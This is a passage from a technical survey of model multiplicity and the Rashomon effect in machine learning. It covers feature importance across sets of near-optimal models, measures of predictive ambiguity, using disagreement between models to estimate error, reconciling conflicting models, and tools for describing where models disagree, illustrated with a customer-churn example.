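Donnelly and colleagues also searched for genes associated with high levels of HIV in infected cells, using 14,614 cells from two donors and 100 candidate features. LINC00486, a little-studied gene, ranked highest, with a 78.4% probability of positive importance. Model class reliance, an older method, gave a range for the gene's importance that included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, which they present as a weakness of that method. They write that RID gives strong evidence that the gene is necessary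 for good models.

The two results are compatible, and the word "necessary" is too strong. In nearly every sample, at least one good tree got no benefit from the gene. The 78.4% means that most good trees did benefit from it, which is a reasonable basis for testing it in the laboratory. "Most" also depends on how the analyst defines the class of models. If the analyst allows twenty cut-off points for the monthly charge and only two for contract type, the class will contain many nearly identical trees that use the monthly charge, and RID counts each one separately.

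### Listing every good tree

RID needs the whole Rashomon set, which researchers could not list for decision trees until recently. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm guaranteed to find every good tree within specified limits. In the paper's comparisons, simpler methods that collect trees trained on many random subsamples mostly produced duplicates or trees not good enough to belong to the set.

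The number of good trees can be enormous. With only ten yes-or-no features and trees up to four levels deep, it can exceed a trillion, according to Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*. Their algorithm, SORTD, lists the trees from best to worst, so an analyst can stop after the best thousand. It scores a tree by

cost = share of cases mislabeled + λ × number of leaves

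where a leaf is an endpoint of the tree and λ is the penalty for each one. Lower costs are better, and a tree belongs to the set if its cost is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest possible cost.

SORTD saves work by building trees from sorted lists of subtrees. Suppose the first question in the tree sends customers left or right. The best two subtrees on the left add 0.10 and 0.40 to the tree's objective value, where lower is better, and the best two on the right add 0.10 and 0.32. The best whole tree has a value of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. To find the next best tree, the algorithm replaces one side at a time, which gives 0.42 or 0.50, and picks the tree with 0.42. It combines the two second-best subtrees only when it needs to.

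Arslan and colleagues report that SORTD is up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS. Stopping early can make importance measures less reliable, because the best thousand trees may all lie within a much smaller margin than the analyst intended, and trees that use a feature differently may come later in the list.

### Features that nobody recorded

Even a complete Rashomon set contains only models that use the recorded features. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, technical support predicts who will leave, but it would add nothing if the company knew who was about to move house. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) propose UNIVERSE, a method for bounding a feature's importance when other relevant features were not recorded.

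They treat the ideal model, which has the missing feature, as a collection of sub-models, one for each value of that feature. Among the 1,000 customers, the sub-model for movers predicts that everyone leaves, and the sub-model for settled customers predicts that everyone stays. Neither uses technical support. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain all the sub-models, the range of importance within it can be widened into a bound on the feature's importance to the ideal model:

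[ min importance − τ − α, max importance + τ + α ]

The term α accounts for sampling error, and τ accounts for differences in the feature's importance between groups, such as movers and settled customers. The analyst must supply τ and the largest error any sub-model makes on the recorded data.

That error can be large. The best rule based on support mislabels 26% of the 1,000 customers, while the movers' sub-model mislabels 60% when applied to everyone. To be sure of including that sub-model in the set, an analyst must allow errors of up to 60%. An analyst who allowed errors only up to 32% would wrongly conclude that support is essential.

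In tests on four partly artificial datasets, the range UNIVERSE produced contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, which was its target. But the tests used the correct values for both τ and the largest error, which an analyst with ordinary records would have to guess.

The researchers also studied loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, in which every near-optimal tree relied on a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best tree was 71% accurate. Even with τ set to zero, the bound on the score's importance reached zero once the set included trees with 68% accuracy. The researchers conclude that other features could easily replace the score. Their result supports only the weaker claim that these data cannot rule out such a replacement, and a bank would still have to find and test those features.

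### Average the explanations or the models?

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues for RID and similar methods. Different researchers can draw conflicting conclusions from the same data if each studies only one model, and importance scores that combine all the good models are more stable. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that a stable score can still be wrong. They recommend averaging the models' predictions and then measuring importance once, on the combined model.

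Their main example is leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), the increase in error after removing a feature and retraining. Its true value is the difference between the lowest error possible without the feature and the lowest error possible with it. Real models do not reach these minimums, so the estimate is off by

estimated importance − true importance = E₋ⱼ − E + sampling error

Here E is the excess risk of the model with all the features, the amount by which its expected error exceeds the minimum. E₋ⱼ is the excess risk of the model without feature j. Excess risk arises because the model class may be unable to represent the best rule, the training data are limited, and training involves random choices such as a network's starting weights. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. Paillard and colleagues argue that the excess risk of flexible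 models usually shrinks more slowly, so it becomes the main source of error.

Averaging importance scores leaves this excess risk in place, but averaging predictions reduces it. Suppose that a house is worth $300,000 and two models predict $290,000 and $310,000. Each has an error of $10,000, and so does the average of their errors. The average of their predictions has no error at all. For B models whose predictions have a correlation of ρ, Paillard and colleagues derive, for squared error,

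error of combined-model importance ≈ error of averaged importance × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/B]

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls to 55% of its former size. The formula assumes that the models with and without the feature have equal systematic error, or bias, so only their variability matters. If removing a feature changes the bias, the improvement may be smaller.

They tested the idea on three artificial problems with 20 features each, using neural networks and random forests. They estimated each feature's true importance from samples of 100,000 cases. With neural networks and 512 cases, measuring LOCO on the combined model gave lower error than averaging scores on all three problems, and it separated relevant from irrelevant features better. In a closer analysis of one problem, averaged scores sometimes varied less between samples, but their larger bias made them less accurate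 overall.

The largest test used UK Biobank records for 46,382 people to find blood proteins that predict body mass index. Paillard and colleagues kept 50 of 2,922 measured proteins and trained ten boosted-tree models. The combined model explained 62% of the variation in body mass index, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. Both the combined model and the importance scores averaged across the individual models identified known markers such as leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. Only the combined model gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins linked to insulin and fat mass. In the averaged scores, the error bars for these two proteins largely overlapped zero.

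It is biologically plausible that these two proteins matter, but nobody knows the true importance of each protein in these data. A breast cancer dataset allows a better check because it has established driver genes, and there too the combined model recovered more of them.

This evidence counts against averaging LOCO scores from imperfect models, but much less against RID. The individual Biobank models had about a fifth more squared error than the combined one, and the researchers deliberately varied the models' settings widely. They did not restrict the average to a Rashomon set or run RID. More importantly, RID's published experiments use a form of permutation importance, which runs the same model on original and scrambled data. Paillard and colleagues show that the main excess-risk terms then cancel, so averaging the models first has no clear theoretical advantage. In their experiments,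 averaging the models first made a substantial difference for LOCO and for SAGE, a version of Shapley values for a whole dataset, but little for a method closely related to permutation importance.

The two approaches also suit different questions. A biologist who wants to know how much information a protein adds to the best possible prediction should combine the models and measure LOCO. An auditor who wants to know how heavily an unseen model might rely on race needs the range, because the average could be low even if one good model relies on race heavily. RID describes how common such reliance is among the good models of a class. For the duplicated monthly charge, LOCO would be zero for each column, while the range of 1.0 to 1.5 would show that a particular model may depend entirely on one of them.

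### The same prediction on different grounds

All of these methods compare models with similar overall accuracy. Two models can also give the same customer the same label while relying on different features. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) call this "decision-basis multiplicity" in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* and measure it in neural networks that differ only in the random parts of their training.

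They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets. For each training setup, they produced pools of 100 networks by varying the starting weights, the order of the training cases, the units randomly switched off during training (dropout), or all three. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a small margin (up to three percentage points) of the best. For pairs of networks that gave the same case the same label, they calculated the share of the most important features that the two had in common. They repeated this with four attribution methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients.

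On the tabular data, the explanations of networks with different starting weights generally had the fewest features in common, even though the networks' labels matched in every comparison. Changing the order of the training cases or the dropout pattern usually left more features in common. The differences between these sources of randomness were smaller for images. Varying the starting weights also often produced the fewest good networks on the tabular data, so the number of good networks was a poor guide to how much their explanations differed.

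Hwang and colleagues point out that conflicting explanations can come from different models, different explanation methods or reruns of a single method. Apicella and colleagues compared each method only with itself, and the four methods don't depend on random sampling as SHAP does, so the differences probably come from the networks. They caution that different attributions do not prove that two networks work differently inside. For example, if two features contain nearly the same information, a small change in the weights could shift the attribution from one to the other.

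*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites evidence that different types of classifier reach similar accuracy on cancer data while ranking substantially different genes highest. It also warns that how much models' predictions conflict does not reliably indicate how much their explanations conflict.

The duplicated column shows that even a perfect agreement score cannot establish that two models use the same features. A regression that uses only column A and one that uses only column B give every customer the same probability, so their kappa and error consistency are both 1. But if a billing fault later corrupts column A, the first regression fails and the second is unaffected. Disagreement is more informative on this point, because two models that give different outputs for the same input cannot be computing the same function.

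The high kappa between the network and the regression in the churn experiment therefore doesn't show that the network gives contract type the same weight as the regression does.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which all models express their predictions as sums over the same library of concepts. Explanations from different training runs can then be compared directly, though the runs may still rely on different concepts.

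An analyst can use a contrastive test to compare more directly how two ordinary churn models make their predictions. The test changes the contract type in customers' records where that change is plausible. If the regression's probabilities fall sharply and the network's barely change, the two models use contract type differently, however often their labels agree on the original records.

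## What disagreement shows about individual predictions

When two churn models give a customer different labels, one of them must be wrong about her. If they agree, they may both be wrong, so the value of their agreement as evidence depends on how often they are wrong together.

### How agreement changes the error rate

Suppose that two models each mislabel 10% of customers and disagree about 12%. With only two possible labels, exactly one model is wrong about each disputed customer. The two error rates add up to 20%, and the disputes account for 12 points of that. The other 8 points come from customers whom both models mislabel. The sum includes these customers twice, so they make up 4% of the total. For error rates e₁ and e₂ and a disagreement rate d,

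share both wrong = (e₁ + e₂ − d) / 2

The models agree about the remaining 88% of customers and are wrong for 4.5% of them (4/88). A label that both models give is therefore less than half as likely to be wrong as a label from one model alone. Each model is right for only half of the disputed customers.

This benefit shrinks as the models share more of their mistakes:

| Disputed customers | Both models wrong | Error among agreed customers |
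|---|---|---|
| 20% (no shared mistakes) | 0% | 0% |
| 18% (independent mistakes) | 1% | 1.2% |
| 12% | 4% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 8% | 8.3% |
| 0% (all mistakes shared) | 10% | 10% |

The churn network and regression are close to the bottom of this table. Under the error rates assumed earlier, each model makes 350 mistakes, and 299 of them are the same, so each is wrong for 25% of all customers and 23% of those on whom the two agree. If staff reviewed all 102 disputed customers and always reached the right answer, they would correct only 51 of the regression's 350 mistakes. Comparing strong language models also catches few mistakes, because they tend to make similar ones.

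### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Two models are only a small sample of all the good ones. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, asked how many people would get a different label from some other model that is about as accurate. They take the Rashomon set around a baseline model, with a margin of ε in the error rate, and define two measures of how far the competing models in it conflict with the baseline:

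- **Ambiguity** is the share of people to whom at least one competing model gives a different label from the baseline's.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of people whose labels would change if one competing model replaced the baseline.

Discrepancy and ambiguity can be far apart. Suppose the task is to predict whether two fair coins land on different sides. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations of heads and tails right, and four classifiers do this, each wrong about a different combination. Take one of them as the baseline. Each of the others disagrees with it on half the cases, so discrepancy is 50%. But for every combination, at least one of the others disagrees with the baseline, so ambiguity is 100%.

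Discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, because the disputed cases cannot outnumber the two models' combined mistakes. Ambiguity has no such limit, because a different competing model can reverse each person's label.

To calculate ambiguity, Marx and colleagues searched, for each person, for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed that person's label. They counted the person as ambiguous if the classifier's error was within the margin. On eight datasets about American defendants and prisoners, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% with a margin of one percentage point. For re-arrest in the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. For violent re-arrest, ambiguity was 72.9% among African-Americans and 37.2% among Caucasians.

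These are worst-case figures for models that were wrong about roughly a third of people, and models with that many errors can disagree about many people while being equally accurate. A classifier built to reverse one person's label may also be one that no analyst would otherwise train. When the researchers compared 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different penalties on the COMPAS re-arrest data, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. These lower figures show how much the labels depend on one routine modelling choice, but the worst-case figures matter to a defendant who wants to know whether any equally good linear model would have favoured him.

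Both measures compare labels, so they can exaggerate small differences in probability. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) instead counts a conflict when two risk estimates differ by at least a chosen amount. If that amount is 0.1, estimates of 0.49 and 0.51 do not conflict, but estimates of 0.60 and 0.90 do, even though both predict that the customer will leave.

### Less conflict than the worst case

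A newer study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), found much more agreement. The data came from RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo trained simple scoring models, which had whole-number weights, on data from earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. They found 78 models with similar accuracy.

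Two models drawn at random from the 78 gave the same label to 91% of people. Nearly 70% of people got the same label from all 78 models, and most of the others were close to the threshold between the two labels. The models agreed this often even though their weights differed considerably.

Singh and Castillo compared this with the lowest agreement that is mathematically possible. If r of K models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given average error rate, disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over people. This gives

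average agreement ≥ 1 − [m(K − m) − t(1 − t)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where m is the average number of models that are wrong about a person and t is the fractional part of m. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, m is 27.3 and the minimum is 54%. The observed 91% is far higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes.

For about 30% of people, the 78 models did not all give the same label, and a search of every good model might find more such people. The study therefore does not show that few people could get a different label from a good model. The researchers also required that predicted risk never fall as a person's record gets worse, and looked for models with similar error rates across groups. These choices may have excluded models that would have given different labels. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they measured agreement among the models their procedure found,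 and left open whether some other acceptable model could reverse a given person's label.

An inmate could be fairly sure that another of the 78 models would give him the same label, but not that the label was right. The researchers' basic scoring models, trained without the search for similar error rates, mislabeled about 35% of the test group. If the 78 models also mislabeled about 35%, an average pair would both be wrong about 30.5% of people, and about 33.5% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong.

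For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This raised accuracy from 64.6% for the basic models to 71.2%. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend fell from 43% to 28%, while the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17% to 31%. The average of the accuracies for reoffenders and non-reoffenders barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.6%. Part of the gain arose because the training data lacked recent non-reoffenders, which made the models predict too much reoffending. Raising the threshold of a single model might have worked about as well. The legal argument for leniency does not depend on this gain in accuracy.

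### Consistency around a single case

Counting the models that disagree can miss fragile agreement. Suppose ten churn models all give a customer a probability of leaving between 0.51 and 0.55. They all predict that she will leave, but a slight change in her record might lower several of those probabilities below 0.5.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a score that would take this into account. It combines the margin of the models' joint prediction (how clearly it favours one label) with how much each model's output varies near the case. They measure that variation by making small random changes to the numerical representation of the case inside each model. Cases with low scores go to a human expert.

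They tested the score on language models that classified text or rows of a table. Checking several models instead of one substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that went unreviewed, and moderately increased the number of cases sent to experts. Fairly small groups of models gave results close to those of the whole Rashomon set. They also prove, assuming smoothness and stability, that a case with a high score under the average of all good models will probably have one in a small group of them too.

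The score cannot detect a mistake that all the models make confidently. If every model has learned that customers with two-year contracts stay, they will all predict that a customer with such a contract who is about to emigrate will stay too. Banerjee and colleagues warn that consistency does not imply correctness.

### Estimating error without labels

The telephone company has to wait to learn which of its current customers will leave, but it can calculate at once how often two models disagree about them. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that for some neural networks, this disagreement is a good estimate of the error rate. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual way of training such networks.) They trained pairs of networks that differed only in random choices or in their training images, then compared the pairs'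 labels for new images. These were the averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

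The match is surprising because two networks with an error rate of 34% could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of the images. Jiang and colleagues explain it by calibration. If we train many copies of a churn network, we can record the share of copies that predict each customer will leave. These shares are calibrated if they match how often customers actually leave. For example, among customers with a share of 80%, 80% leave.

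Two random copies disagree about a customer in this group with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A random copy is wrong about 20% of those who leave and 80% of those who stay, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The two rates are equal in every other group too, so average disagreement equals average error. But if only 60% of the group leave, the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%, while disagreement stays at 32%.

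Disagreement and error are equal on average but not in individual cases. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal in which disagreement was higher than error in many cases and lower in many others, and the differences cancelled out. A company could therefore use disagreement to learn its model's error rate without learning which predictions were wrong.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and argued that the theory may be impractical. They found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an analyst most needs a warning. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which an analyst could use to calculate the error directly. Jiang and colleagues had conceded this point, but thought that calibration could probably be assumed when the new data resemble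 the training data.

The method sometimes fails when the test data differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks to recognize seven kinds of object in one style of image, such as photographs, and tested them on other styles, such as cartoons and sketches. For networks first trained on a large general collection of images, disagreement roughly matched error except in three combinations of training and test styles, and an analyst without labels would not have known which combinations to distrust. Two of the three involved training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches.

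*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Baek and others (2022) found that under many kinds of change in the data, agreement between models on the new data rises linearly with their agreement on the original data. An analyst can use such a line to estimate accuracy only if accuracy follows a similar line, and confirming that requires some labels from the changed data.

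The Catalan results suggest that disagreement can badly underestimate error in records about people. Pairs of models disagreed on 9% of inmates, while the basic scoring models misclassified 35%. This is not a direct test, because the 78 models came from a deliberate search rather than random retraining, but the gap has a plausible explanation. The image networks had fitted their training data almost perfectly, probably including its noise, so different copies gave different predictions for uncertain cases. Simple models tend to give such cases the same label. In the extreme case, a logistic regression retrained on the same churn records gives the same labels every time, so its disagreement with itself is zero whatever its error rate.

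### Where disagreement comes from

Two models may disagree about a customer because training involves random choices, because they are different types of model, because the data include few customers like her, or because some of the training labels are wrong. An analyst can investigate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible source | What to change | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
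| Random training choices | Retrain on the same data with different starting weights or a different order of cases | Copies of one model disagree |
| Type of model | Train several copies of each type on the same features | Different types disagree more than copies of one type |
| Sparse data | Train on half the records, then on all of them | Disagreement falls as records are added |
| Wrong labels | Check a sample of labels against the original documents, correct them and retrain | Disagreement falls after the corrections |

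Apicella and colleagues took the first approach. In pools of 100 networks, they measured the share of test cases on which at least two good networks gave different labels. On tabular data, starting weights were usually the largest single source of conflict, and varying them alone caused about as much as varying every random choice at once. Up to about half of the CIFAR-10 images received conflicting labels, compared with less than a fifth of the clothing pictures in most tests. In several datasets, a small group of cases accounted for most of the conflict.

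When models disagree mainly about one group, they may have too little data on that group. In *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) discuss systems in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their records. They argue that strong disagreement about certain people may mean that the data do not determine the right predictions for them. If the telephone company has only 20 customers over 90, for example, many different rules for that age group would fit its records almost equally well.

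Noise is harder to separate from the other sources. Apicella and colleagues cite work by Lesia Semenova and others showing that noisier data tend to enlarge the Rashomon set. But a customer whom the company wrongly recorded as leaving looks the same in the table as one who left unexpectedly. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a final bill. Collecting more records would eventually reduce disagreement due to sparse data, but some customers would still be unpredictable.

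The sources also interact, so an analyst cannot divide the disagreement about one customer into separate shares. For example, random starting weights matter partly because several solutions fit the data, and they might have little effect with more data. The tests in the table show which changes would reduce disagreement overall, and this is usually what a company needs to know.

### Reconciling models that disagree

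If two models give very different probabilities for the same group of people, at least one must be wrong about the group's average, and outcomes can show which. Aaron Roth and others turned this observation into a method for reconciling models in 2023. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, developed a practical version that uses validation data, meaning labelled cases kept out of training:

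1. Find the two models whose probabilities differ most on the validation cases.
2. Collect the cases where one model's probability is higher than the other's by more than a set amount, choosing whichever direction is more common.
3. Use the outcomes to find which model predicts worse on these cases.
4. Shift that model's probabilities by a constant, partly towards the observed outcomes and partly towards the original average of all the models.
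5. Keep the shift only if it reduces the model's squared error on these cases by a minimum amount. If it does, apply the same shift to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction.
6. Repeat until the models nearly agree or no shift passes the test.

Suppose that model A gives each of 200 customers a 0.70 probability of leaving, model B gives each 0.40, and 45% of them leave. A is further from the truth. If the average of all the models is 0.55 and the two targets have equal weight, the shift is

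0.5 × (0.45 − 0.70) + 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.70) = −0.20

This moves A to 0.50 and lowers its average squared error from 0.31 to 0.25.

Every accepted shift reduces the error on the validation cases, and error cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must eventually stop. It may stop before the models agree. A shift could also make predictions worse for new customers, because the reduction in error is guaranteed only on the validation cases.

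Haghighat and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with 25 good models for each. They counted how often two models' probabilities differed by more than 0.05. Reconciliation reduced these disagreements by 91% to nearly 100%. Accuracy was between 0.7% lower and 2.6% higher than with averaging the original models.

Reconciliation cannot correct a mistake that all the models share. If every model predicts a 0.60 probability of leaving for a group in which only 30% leave, the models agree, so nothing triggers a correction. Haghighat and colleagues therefore add "local patching", which compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar validation cases and shifts the predictions if the errors are mostly in one direction. Used alone, patching lowered accuracy on all four datasets.

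Their main evidence for patching is a smaller average gap between each prediction and the outcomes of 30 similar cases. On this measure, an overconfident prediction can score better than a correct one. If 30% of similar customers leave, the correct probability of 0.30 has an average gap of 0.42, while a probability of zero has a gap of only 0.30. Majority voting, which pushes predictions towards 0 or 1, had the smallest gap on every dataset. The smaller gap after patching is therefore weak evidence that patching made the probabilities more accurate.

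### Agreement without coordination

Eaton and colleagues study when two models will agree without any such correction, even if separate teams train them on separate samples from the same source. They measure disagreement D as the average squared difference between the models' predictions. Their method, which they call midpoint anchoring, relies on an identity:

D = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average)

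where each error is a mean squared error. In the earlier example of a $300,000 house that two models value at $290,000 and $310,000, each has a squared error of 100 (in thousands of dollars) and their average has none, so D is 2 × 200 = 400, the square of the 20 between them.

The identity means that two models can disagree strongly only if averaging them would reduce error a lot. If a training method produces models whose error is close to the lowest possible in a class that includes their average, averaging can reduce error only slightly, so the models must nearly agree. The averaged model is needed only for the proof, so nobody has to build it.

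The average of two neural networks with n units each is a network with 2n units. If both networks are nearly as good as any network of size n,

D ≤ 4 × (lowest error at size n − lowest error at size 2n + ε)

where ε is how far each network may be from the best of its size. Regression trees have a similar guarantee, with depth in place of size. So does stacking, which fits a regression to the predictions of several models, with the number of models in place of size. For gradient boosting, which adds small models one after another, the bound on D shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

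These guarantees can still permit noticeable differences. Suppose that doubling the size of a churn network would reduce the lowest possible squared error from 0.160 to 0.155, and that ε is zero. D is then at most 0.02, which allows a typical difference of 0.14 between the two models' probabilities, enough to give many customers near the threshold conflicting labels. For neural networks, the guarantee also requires training to find nearly the best network of a given size, which ordinary training may not do.

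Models can agree this closely without being accurate. If the two models had valued the $300,000 house at $340,000 and $360,000, D would still be 400. Large, well-trained models from two teams may agree closely because neither can improve much using the available features, even if those features predict the outcome badly. The disagreement between the models would then be a poor estimate of their error.

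### Does removing disagreement remove information?

Haghighat and colleagues describe reconciled predictions as "more difficult to challenge than any single model". Heilmann and colleagues think people should be able to see when a prediction is open to challenge. If equally good models disagree about someone, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of model, and that person has a reason to contest it. Marx and colleagues likewise recommend that developers report multiplicity the way they report test error, and decide case by case what to do about it.

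Some corrections lose no useful information. If outcomes show that model A overestimates the risk for a group, its disagreement with model B was a sign of that mistake, and the correction uses it. But reconciliation also pulls predictions towards the average of the models, which can hide that the data do not settle a case. The "outlier correction" that Haghighat and colleagues offer as an extra step is riskier. It reverses a training label when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it. Some of these labels will be clerical errors, but others will belong to customers who did leave unexpectedly, and reversing them trains the next models to predict that such customers will stay.

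Reconciliation also makes later agreement less informative. Suppose two models are each wrong about a third of people and disagree on 20% of them. Where they agree, their error rate is about 29%. If reconciliation removes all the disagreement without improving accuracy, the models share every mistake, and their error rate where they agree rises to a third. A company that wants to use disagreement to find doubtful predictions should therefore keep the original predictions as well as the reconciled ones.

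## Whether practitioners can use disagreement between models

If two churn models disagree about 98 of 1,400 customers, the telephone company can easily list those customers, but the list doesn't show what they have in common or which model is right about them. Several methods describe where models disagree, and a few experiments have tested how people respond to conflicting advice.

### Discrepancy intervals

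A discrepancy interval is a range of feature values in which models of similar accuracy give conflicting labels. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, developed a method called DIG to find these ranges. In their example, a bank's model rejects a loan applicant aged 38, and DIG shows the analyst that comparable models disagree between the ages of 38 and 40.

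DIG needs the training cases and a pool of models that it can run, but not the models' internals. It works as follows:

1. Connect each training case to its nearest neighbours that have a different predicted label. Also connect neighbouring cases if the models disagree about at least one of them.
2. Create an artificial case halfway along each connection and run all the models on it.
3. Split the connection there, and repeat the process on any half where the predicted label changes or the models disagree.
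4. For a new case, return the nearest intervals and the real training cases on either side of them.

Suppose two customers differ only in their monthly charges, $60 and $100. Two models both predict that the $60 customer will stay and the $100 customer will leave, but they disagree between $73 and $86. A search can estimate this range by testing midpoints. The models disagree at the first midpoint, $80, and agree at the next two, $70 and $90, so the estimated interval is $70 to $90. Two more rounds narrow it to $72.50 to $87.50. The models disagree over 87% of that interval, and Renard and colleagues call this percentage the interval's precision.

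Renard and colleagues tested DIG on five datasets. On a churn dataset, average precision was 0.94, compared with 0.27 without halving. More halving necessarily narrows the intervals, so this result mainly confirms that the search works as designed. Finding all the regions where models disagree was harder. When they used the points DIG found to predict whether the models would disagree about new cases, the F1 score was only 0.45 on the churn data. A rival method that sampled artificial cases at random scored 0.50. A better classifier trained on DIG's points reached 0.59, so part of the problem was how DIG matched new cases to those points.

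The company can run both models to see whether they disagree about a customer, so it doesn't need DIG for that. But the low score suggests that the nearest interval may not explain the disagreement. The tests also left out categorical features. Contract type, which may be the most important feature in the churn data, is categorical, with no halfway point between a monthly contract and a two-year one.

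Renard and colleagues did not test DIG with users, but one of their examples suggests a practical use. In data on Boston house prices, one cluster of disagreements between the models lay in areas with high crime rates, which the training data covered poorly. An analyst who knows this can collect more data from such areas.

### Learning from disagreement

In *Learning-From-Disagreement*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) train a third model to recognize which cases each of two models picks out. Their method needs both models' scores for a set of labelled cases, and descriptive "meta-features" that the analyst chooses. These need not be inputs to either model. For example, a telephone company comparing two churn models could use the number of complaints, even if neither model used it.

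1. Rank the cases by each model's score and take the same share from the top of both rankings, such as 15%.
2. Keep the cases that only one model picked.
3. Separate the correct picks from the false alarms.
4. For each of these two groups, train a classifier to predict from the meta-features which model picked the case.
5. Use SHAP to find the meta-features that distinguish one model's picks from the other's.

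If each model flags the same share of cases, the models can't disagree merely because one flags more. It is also important to separate correct picks from false alarms. Wang and colleagues compared two models that predict clicks on advertisements. One caught more of the clicks on sites with high click rates but also raised more false alarms there, because it gave those sites higher scores. The higher scores are no reason to prefer that model for those sites.

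Another comparison gave clearer guidance. It tested two models on recognizing restaurants from credit card transactions, using data from about 3.8 million merchants. Among less active merchants, a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, identified more of the restaurants and misclassified fewer other businesses as restaurants than a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns. The recurrent network was therefore the better choice for those merchants.

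Wang and colleagues combined a logistic regression with a neural network to predict clicks, using weights that varied with 15 meta-features. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random click above a random non-click. On a day of data not used for training, the combination reached 0.746, while the better of the two models alone reached 0.740. They did not report the AUC of a simple average of the two models, so it is unclear how much of this small gain came from studying the disagreements.

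The method compares only two models at a time and needs enough disagreements to train on. It can also give contradictory advice. For example, if one model is better for customers with high bills and the other for customers with many complaints, the advice conflicts for a customer with both. SHAP shows which meta-features the third model uses to tell the cases apart, but these may only be correlated with the reason the original models differ. Eight machine learning experts gave Wang and colleagues favourable feedback, but four of the experts were co-authors, and the study did not measure whether the method improved anyone's decisions.

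### Simpler and newer descriptions

In *Visualizing the Implicit Model Selection Tradeoff*, He and Shaposhnik (2023) train an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, to predict where two models agree and where they differ. An analyst can read the interpretable model directly, without needing SHAP.

*VERBA* (2025) gives a language model a sample of cases with two models' outputs and prompts it to describe the ranges of feature values in which the two models differ. A fluent description could be wrong, but an analyst can check it by running the two models on more cases from those ranges.

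*VAR* (Iin, 2025) presents a tool that plots many decision trees of similar accuracy together, so that developers can see which do well on a second criterion. Its evaluation consists of comments from five experts, who praised it. *XALIGN* (2026) compares different explanations of the same model, partly because the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed lacked good ways to resolve conflicts between explanations.

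*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) reports that disagreement between image models can be predicted. In its main test, the correlation between predicted and measured disagreement was 0.71 to 0.75. This disagreement is in how the models represent an image internally, so the result may not apply when models assign different labels.

### How people respond to a second opinion

The controlled experiments on conflicting advice recruited lay participants online rather than data scientists. The experiments also measured how people use a model's predictions, not how they choose a model.

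In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the predictions of a model that was wrong about eight of the reviews. Some participants also saw the words that supported each prediction, and some saw a second model's opposite prediction with its own supporting words.

Participants who saw the opposing model followed the original model's wrong predictions less often than those who saw only one explanation, and they reported less trust in the predictions. Their accuracy did not change significantly. If it stayed exactly the same, they must have gained as many correct answers on the eight reviews the original model got wrong as they lost on the other 12. Participants who saw evidence for and against the prediction from a single model relied on it more, so extra information alone does not explain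 the effect. Reingold and colleagues chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so participants never saw the models agree.

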